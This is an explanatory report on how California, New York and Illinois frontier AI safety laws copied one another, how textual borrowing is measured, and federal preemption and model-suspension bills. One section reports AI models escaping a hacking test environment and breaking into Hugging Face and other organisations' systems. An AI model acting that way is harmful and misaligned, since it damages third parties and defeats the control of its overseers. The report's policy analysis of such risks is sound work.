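| Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a basic report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; do not silence or punish whistleblowers |
| A developer that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarise its risk assessments for each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

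The mistake is easy to make because California's fine of up to $1 million applies only to the larger developers. A smaller company that conceals an incident still breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek that fine. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for speaking up. New York and Illinois also fine only large frontier developers for failing to report an incident.

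### New York passed one law and kept another

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Their version was closer than SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, with the same compute threshold, cost threshold and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and it barred developers from releasing unsafe models.

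The penalties match too. The Assembly committee reports that RAISE allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 set its fines at up to 10% and 30% of a model's training cost, which gives the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train. Given how much else the bills have in common, New York's drafters probably converted California's percentages into dollars, though they may have just chosen round numbers. They also added a category for cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. CSIS links this addition to DeepSeek's release of such a model in January 2025.

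Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make to a bill after the governor signs it. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul first offered to replace all of RAISE with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. The sponsors refused and talks stalled. The two sides later reached a compromise, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

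In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she made her signature conditional on the agreed changes. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the text that legislators had passed in June. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

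The new text reproduces California's definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer almost word for word. It also repeats California's list of ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. But the sponsors won several changes:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and the clock starts once they have good reason to believe one has occurred.
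- A framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk. California asks only how it "approaches" them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law. Large developers must register with it by filing a disclosure statement, and they pay its costs.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

In return they gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost the test based on computing cost, which would have covered well-funded start-ups and Chinese developers with little revenue. The final law also omits the whistleblower protections in an early draft.

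Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), mentioned millions of dollars of lobbying against the bill. Andrews also attributes the changes partly to industry pressure. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the outcome because companies would have fewer different rules to follow. Bores called the outcome proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

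Hochul proposed the California text less than three months after Newsom signed it, too soon to learn from its results. But she knew that another governor with a large technology industry had accepted it and that at least one frontier developer supported it. Competition probably mattered too. A New York law stricter than California's would have made the state less attractive to AI companies, and companies had reason to want the clearest concessions she obtained, which were on release, penalties and scope.

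### Illinois borrows from both

Illinois legislators considered several frontier AI bills in the 2025–2026 session that took quite different approaches. *SB3312* followed California so closely that it proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Another bill repeated California's legislative findings almost word for word. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined frontier safety with child protection, as Utah's HB 286 did, and included outside audits.

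Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would instead have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules.

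The bill that succeeded, SB 315, moved quickly once it was amended. It had sat in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". On 11 May 2026 its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments that turned it into a frontier AI bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Didech carried it in the House, and Cunningham and Republicans in both chambers signed on as chief co-sponsors.

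The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reported broad support from industry leaders along with some unease. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July.

The text that both chambers passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines its two predecessors. The definitions and the framework list come from California, including the weaker verb "approaches", and so do the protections for whistleblowers that New York had dropped. The 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and the $3 million fine for repeat violations come from New York. (CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the bill sets 72 hours.)

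A shared drafting error confirms the Illinois law's link with New York's. Both laws define a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer". But New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. The Illinois law uses the same undefined term in the same place. Like the typing errors Walker found in copies of California's fair trade law, this shared mistake is hard to explain except by copying.

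Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement, which California and New York had both considered and abandoned. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the framework and disclosure rules. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

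Two other states have related bills. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses the same thresholds as the enacted laws and makes outside evaluation optional. Michigan HB 4668 would require audits but, unlike the template, defines its scope by spending. It covers models that cost over $5 million in computing, from developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models in the previous year. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the Michigan bill was not close to final approval.

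### Did the three states coordinate?

In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Joseph Dunne of George Washington University describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". Dunne's evidence is that they share their scope, definitions and core duties. On this account, California supplied the transparency rules, New York added incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. CSIS also reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, but it does not name them or say what they did.

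The legislative histories make it unlikely that the states planned a division of labour in advance. California's law already required incident reports, so New York did not need to contribute that requirement. California's legislators tried to require audits but gave them up under pressure, and New York's sponsors also included audits in an early draft. New York passed a bill with a different design, and its sponsors resisted when Hochul later proposed the California text. In Illinois, legislators were still considering a liability shield three months before they passed SB 315.

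There is much better evidence that the later states deliberately aligned their laws with the earlier ones. Hochul offered her legislature California's wording. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on California's and New York's laws. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) presents the law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Illinois could pursue that aim by copying existing laws, even if California and New York had agreed to nothing beforehand.

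The shared experts CSIS names link California with Europe but do not link the three states with one another. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was vice chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired another of the code's working groups soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Correspondence between the sponsors' offices or a shared draft from before June 2025 would be stronger evidence of a common plan, but Dunne and CSIS cite neither.

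## How can borrowing be told from coincidence?

The California, New York and Illinois laws share whole paragraphs, so readers can see that they are related without using statistics. Comparisons between countries are usually harder. Researchers can measure how much wording two bills share, model which governments act and when, or reconstruct how a particular bill came to be written. They often need more than one of these methods.

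### Measuring shared wording

The simplest measure counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, a program lists every five-word run in one bill and counts how many also occur in another. Short runs pick up phrases that any lawyer might write, while long runs miss passages in which a drafter has changed a few words. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a study of the advice that states give schools, therefore counts runs of five, eight and ten words. It does not use matches to infer which document copied the other. In one of its examples, guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares text with a template by the group TeachAI, so anyone who compared only the two states might conclude that one had copied the other.

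The Smith–Waterman algorithm copes better with small edits. Two scientists developed it in 1981 to match genetic sequences, and it finds the pair of passages in two texts that align best:

1. The program writes one bill's words along the top of a grid and the other's down the side.
2. The researcher sets a reward for two words that match, a penalty for two that don't, and a penalty for a gap, which means skipping a word in one text.
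3. The program fills each cell with the best score of any alignment ending at that pair of words. If *s* is the reward or penalty for pairing words *i* and *j*, and *g* is the gap penalty, the score is H(i,j) = max{0, H(i−1,j−1) + s, H(i−1,j) − g, H(i,j−1) − g}.
4. It finds the highest score in the grid and traces the alignment back to the zero where it began.

The zero in the formula lets an alignment begin anywhere, so two long bills can score highly on the strength of one shared section.

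*Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied the algorithm to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computing, so it aligned each bill with the 500 that a search tool ranked as most similar. This produced about 225 million alignments with a median score of 18. Only about 43,000, or one in 5,200, scored above 1,000.

Stock phrases that have nothing to do with a bill's policy, such as an enacting clause that begins "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly," can raise these scores. To make common language count for less, Linder and colleagues multiplied each score by one minus the passage's average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen alignments.

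They then checked their scores against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Pairs scoring above 100 were very likely to appear in the same table, but most pairs in the same table scored lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but bills can propose similar policies and still score low. In another test, aggregate scores were about 46% higher for states that earlier research had found tend to follow one another. That supports using shared text to study how policies spread, though it cannot show who copied whom in a particular case.

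Text comparison is also much less useful across languages. A translator chooses new words, so the typing errors and odd phrases that best reveal copying tend to disappear.

### What these methods have found in AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills for language from three model bills, which are templates that legislators can adapt. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or better in the bill. They ignored sentences of fewer than ten words.

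A template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law matched 12 bills. One reportedly developed by the software company Workday matched nine, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, matched four. Together they matched at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total. Which bills count as matches depends on the threshold. Journalists had linked six state bills to Workday's template, but Connecticut's fell below the threshold, while an Oklahoma bill the journalists had not named met it.

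None of the three templates is a frontier safety bill, and the data end in mid-April 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It finds that copying between states is rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. By that standard, the three frontier laws are unusual because they also share operative duties.

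A shared definition can also mislead. According to the Illinois General Assembly text, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability shares at least 25 consecutive words with California's definition of an AI model, but it took a very different approach to regulation. Much of the shared wording resembles a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2023, so both states may have drawn on that.

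*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares the aims of AI policies instead of their wording. This can find the same idea in different words, but it misses the clues in wording that point to a particular source.

### One definition in three laws

All three state laws define "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the opening clause of the definition, from "a foreseeable and material risk" to "any of the following", is 61 words long and contains 57 five-word runs. The table compares this clause with the replacement text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's final SB 315, and the definition of "critical harm" that New York legislators passed in June 2025, as given in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The count ignores capitals and punctuation.

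| Law | How it describes the scale of harm | California's five-word runs that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "50 people or more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)" | 57 of 57 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "50 people or more than $1,000,000,000" | 50 of 57 (88%) |
| New York RAISE, 2026 text | "fifty people or more than one billion dollars" | 47 of 57 (82%) |
| New York RAISE, 2025 text | "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | 0 of 57 |

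Illinois appears closer to California than New York does. But with a reward of 2 for each match and a penalty of 1 for each mismatch or gap, Smith–Waterman reverses the order, giving New York 116 and Illinois 113 out of a possible 122. The three clauses differ only in how they write numbers, so neither score can show whether Illinois took the definition from California or from New York.

New York's 2025 text scores zero even though it covers much the same kind of disaster and also sets a $1 billion figure. It uses SB 1047's term "critical harm". A researcher who relied only on five-word runs would miss the connection.

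Other evidence is needed to show which text was copied from which. Before its September 2025 amendments, SB 53 defined catastrophic risk in terms of "a large developer" and a "foundation model", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis has "a frontier developer" and "a frontier model" instead. New York's 2026 text uses the later wording, so its drafters were probably working from California's final version or something based on it. An older template that both states used separately would be unlikely to contain those late changes.

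New York's legislative findings also suggest borrowing. Like California's, they mention AI's potential in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", although wildfires are a more obvious concern in California. New York's drafters evidently edited what they borrowed, since they left out California's finding about whistleblowers, which would have made little sense in a law without whistleblower protections.

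### Modelling when governments act

Event history analysis, the method behind Shipan and Volden's study of smoking laws, uses dates instead of wording. Each government stays in the data until it adopts the policy. A common version of the model is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bX + cN

Here *p* is the chance that a government adopts the policy in a given year if it has not already done so. *X* stands for traits such as wealth or party control, and *N* for exposure to other adopters, such as the share of neighbours with the law. The term *a* can vary by year to absorb events that affect every government equally. If *c* is clearly positive, governments are more likely to act when others they are exposed to have acted, after allowing for their own traits.

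The method cannot rule out an unmeasured influence that affects neighbours together. An AI accident, for example, might alarm only the countries with large AI companies. If those countries were also neighbours in the model, their similar reactions would look like diffusion.

Frontier AI laws are also too few for the method to work well. Only three American states have enacted one, and a common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each factor in the model. Counting introduced bills would enlarge the sample but mix very different kinds of bills. Langehennig and Roney's *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (2026) classifies one in four state AI bills as purely procedural, meaning they only set up task forces, studies or reports.

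Introduction dates can mislead because a bill's subject may change later. SB 315 became an AI bill only in May 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) traces it to 24 January 2025, when it would have amended a law on predatory loans. A dataset based on introduction dates would place the Illinois bill eight months before California enacted its law. Congress reuses bills in the same way. The bill that became the 900-page Affordable Care Act began as seven pages on mortgage assistance for service personnel, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

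States may also behave alike because they have similar characteristics. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, find that richer states have more failed AI bills and a higher failure rate. Two rich states may therefore have similar records on AI bills without either having influenced the other.

### Reconstructing how a bill was written

Process tracing follows one bill closely. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left in the record, and then puts drafts, hearings, explanatory notes and sponsors' statements in order by date. The most useful finding is one that only one explanation predicts, such as a governor sending another state's text to her own legislature.

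Hochul did almost exactly that when she proposed a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Her proposal shows who borrowed from whom, which the overlap scores could not show. Lawyers' summaries are weaker evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled substantially after" the two earlier laws, but a lawyer could conclude that just by reading all three.

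Official statements of a bill's sources also need some caution. In SB 53's findings, legislators credit the governor's working group and testimony from legislative hearings. They had good reason to credit the group, since Newsom had vetoed their previous AI safety bill partly for lacking such a study. They had less reason to name any company or campaign group that supplied wording, and a private conversation may leave no record.

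### Did American and European rules evolve together?

CSIS's case that the American and European frameworks "evolved together", instead of spreading from Brussels, rests on dates and shared personnel.

The dates support this account best for the compute threshold. Biden's order appeared in October 2023, while EU negotiators were still working on their rules for general-purpose models. CSIS says the order's threshold became a benchmark for the negotiators, but they chose 10^25, a tenth of Biden's figure. EU legislators never considered a shutdown requirement, so the one in SB 1047 did not come from the EU.

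For the other provisions, the dates allow for European influence. The EU enacted its AI Act 15 months before California enacted SB 53. The EU published the final code of practice under the Act on 10 July 2025, within days of Wiener's announcement that he was adding safety frameworks to SB 53. The final code came too late to have been his source, but drafts had been public since November 2024. The code and SB 53 both set reporting deadlines according to an incident's severity, and both include a 15-day deadline. California might have taken that from Europe, or both might have followed older reporting rules.

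Many of the same people and organizations were involved in the different frameworks. Besides Bengio and Bommasani, CSIS points to companies such as Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which commented on nearly all the frameworks. Many of the same civil society groups also took part, and some had the same philanthropic funders. But these connections are also compatible with a Brussels effect, because an expert who had worked on the European code could have brought its ideas to California. CSIS does not trace any provision to a particular person.

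Coevolution is therefore a plausible explanation for the broad design that the two sides share. It adds little to explaining New York's and Illinois's laws, where there is direct evidence of copying. It is also hard to disprove, because almost any resemblance between well-connected governments fits it. A closely matching law from a country with few links to these experts and companies would be better evidence of copying.

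### The Hugging Face breach as a common shock

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an environment built to test their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests, according to Mondaq (2026). Mondaq and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describe several proposals that followed in the United States and Britain.

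| Country and date in 2026 | Proposal | Link to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act: developers must keep the means to suspend or shut down advanced systems | Introduced in the week the news broke |
| United States, 3 September | Announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence | Followed the breach, but this alone does not establish a link |
| United States, 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act: federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | Sponsors cited the breach |
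| Britain, September | Private member's bill to ban superintelligence | Mondaq presents it as following the breach and similar incidents |
| Britain, 2026 | House of Lords amendments letting a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down as a last resort | Mondaq discusses both but does not say that one caused the other |

A common shock explains why legislators acted at the same time better than it explains why they chose the same text. The proposals differ a good deal. The American shutdown bill places a duty on developers, while the British amendments would give a minister a power. The return of the shutdown idea looks like a reaction to events. In a review that ran to June 2026, CSIS found that the shutdown provision had lost support and appeared in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, but a month later it was before Congress.

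The breach seems to have influenced individual legislators more than governments. Britain's Cabinet Office rejected the Lords amendments, saying the country could not "simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. In September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

Earlier drafts, such as the FRONTIER Act's from June, are the best evidence of whether a bill responded to a shock or was already planned. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence. If a version from before July exists, the breach can explain when an MP introduced the bill but not where its ideas came from.

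## Is Congress turning the state laws into a national one?

The FRONTIER Act repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk, so part of the state template has already reached Congress. Members can bring ideas from their home states, and Obernolte represents a California district. State laws also create demand for a federal one, since companies that must follow several state laws have a reason to ask Congress for a single replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported in May that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for one. At the event it covered, Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

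Because Congress can preempt state laws, the dispute is about who sets the rules as well as what they require. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar them from going further. Even a federal act that copied SB 53 word for word could leave Californians worse off in the long run if it barred the state from ever strengthening the law. A legislator may therefore support every duty in a bill but vote against it because of its preemption clause.

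### Attempts to stop the states

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the first attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The ban would have lasted ten years, and the proposal included no federal safety rules. The House passed a version, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump next tried Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also threatened to withhold federal money. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding, which makes it a clear case of attempted coercion. Dunne credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. New York's governor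 still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following spring. Party loyalty can't fully explain why some states retreated and others didn't, because Democrats govern Colorado as well as New York and Illinois.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but spare laws of general application, child protection laws, zoning laws and rules on a state's own use of AI. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. This time the administration offered something in exchange, including protections for children and against higher energy costs, but it proposed no safety duties for frontier developers. In *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, Proskauer doubted that Congress would enact such sweeping preemption, citing the 99–1 vote as the best evidence.

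### What the House bills borrow, add and override

Hawley and Blumenthal's risk evaluation bill borrows little from the three state laws. It calls for government tests before release, whereas all three state laws leave the release decision to the developer.

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, was much closer to the state template. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the same revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports as California's law. The draft went further than California by requiring every large frontier developer to hire a licensed outside body, which would have checked whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. It also would have protected contractors as well as employees who reported violations, although California's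 legislators had dropped contractors from SB 53.

By the time the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, they had changed most of these terms.

| Subject | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Closest state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the heavier duties begin | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years | All three for the draft; none for the bill |
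| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | California for the draft; New York and Illinois for the bill |
| Outside checks | Licensed body judges compliance and adequacy for all large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed body judges adequacy for very large ones | Illinois, for the compliance audit only |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | No provision | California and Illinois |
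| Government power to suspend a model | None | Yes | None |
| State laws it overrides | Any aimed specifically at AI model development, for three years | Those on three frontier safety subjects, with no end date | None |

The changes suggest the drafters were following the states closely. The 72-hour deadline is weak evidence on its own, but the U.S. House text also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, as New York and Illinois do. Its audit rules match those of Illinois on auditor independence, payment terms and the 30 days allowed for publishing a redacted report. Governor Pritzker had signed the Illinois law only 17 days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

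The new threshold is a federal invention. Unlike California's revenue test, it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet earned much.

Preemption was the part of the June draft that drew the most opposition. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that Trahan had faced significant criticism over preemption before the draft came out.

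The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but permanent. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The word "new" makes it arguable whether the clause covers laws already in force. The sponsors clearly intend it to, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets.

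The three areas include neither whistleblower protection nor bans on releasing dangerous models. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would therefore probably survive, and a state might try to revive the ban that New York's sponsors gave up in 2025. Companies would have an argument against such a ban, because a companion clause preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they place no duties on developers over a model's "release".

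### A Senate proposal and a company's draft

In September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The senators had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

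These terms resemble the release bans in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE more than anything the states enacted. If the Senate passed something similar, it would revive a rejected state idea and displace the state laws that passed.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, posted her own concerns on social media, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that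 states could exceed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that laboratories could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the outcome, which is also the rule in Illinois. The draft would override some state laws, including California's.

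Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", so its position is consistent if its own draft counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If Congress adopted Anthropic's wording, the company would be the private author of a text that legislatures pass along, like the druggists' association in Walker's account of fair trade laws.

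### Who could halt a model, and when?

None of the three state laws lets a government suspend a model. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, singles out the bill's emergency power as unique. Anthropic's draft contains a different version of it. (The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would give a shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).)

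| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, according to news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the new Under Secretary for AI Security | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| On what finding? | An "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
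| From what causes? | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; escape from control | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; escape from the developer's control |
| When does the halt begin? | When the company receives the order | After the judge approves it |
| May other federal bodies act on the same danger? | No, and the bar covers the President | No |

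Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The company could then ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

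A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written facts and reasons. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who violated an order binding them could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

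Until the Secretary issued a final order, a company could go to court only to argue that the law was unconstitutional. After that, the federal district court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a test that tends to favour the government. A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed whether the order was justified. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the government persuaded a judge, who might act quickly in an emergency.

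The argument for the faster power is that an escaped model could do great damage in the hours or days a court needs. Requiring officials to go to a judge first could guard against mistakes and against attempts to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has its own reasons to worry about this. CNA reports that the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to CSIS, an export control directive of 12 June blocked non-US citizens from using two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable.

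Each text would limit such improvised action by making its own procedure the only one. But the FRONTIER Act's limit covers only restrictions that rest at least substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president who cited espionage or trade policy instead might still be able to use export controls.

The word "imminent" may also restrain the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe already qualifies. A court might well read the term more strictly, but it could do so only after a final order.

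### Is SB 53 strong enough for a whole country?

CSIS makes the best case for building a federal law on the state ones. It calls the states test beds for AI policy, where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. Borrowing from the laws that passed could speed up national legislation and spare companies a patchwork of rules. Political evidence supports this, since California's text has now passed, with changes, in three large states. The largest developers also already have to write most of the required documents for California, so a national version would cost them little more.

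Obernolte put the case for uniformity more simply to the Los Angeles Times: "You don't want to have 50 different state requirements for every single product." So far, though, the three state frontier laws share most of their wording.

ARI argues against using SB 53 in a paper that calls the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" for the country. It identifies four gaps:

- *Verification.* Nobody regularly checks whether companies keep their promises, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.
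- *Standards.* A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version.
- *Updating.* California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 when it needs to. Congress may take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change.
- *Emergencies.* If a company finds that a model already in use poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

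The third gap matters most to the choice between a state and a federal law, because it would make the same text weaker as federal law than as California law. A federal ceiling on state laws would make the problem worse by preventing states from fixing what Congress had left out. It would also weaken CSIS's argument, since states can hardly test policies they may no longer adopt.

The FRONTIER Act addresses all four gaps to some extent. It adds audits, a licensed evaluator to judge whether frameworks are good enough, minimum requirements that officials can revise, and the emergency power. But officials could only raise the compute and spending thresholds. If better methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

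In its response to the bill, ARI still objected that the preemption had no end date and that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. If the outside assessor disagreed, it could only recommend changes, report its concerns and refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, because the bill gives it no veto over a release.

### Where the bills stood after the November elections

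By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals:

- **Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill:** not law, and due to lapse in January unless Congress acts first.
- **Great American AI Act:** never introduced as a single bill, because its sponsors split it up.
- **FRONTIER Act:** before two House committees, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.
- **Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz proposal:** no agreed bill. In November Cruz still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported.
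- **Anthropic's draft:** a company proposal that lawmakers had seen but not introduced.

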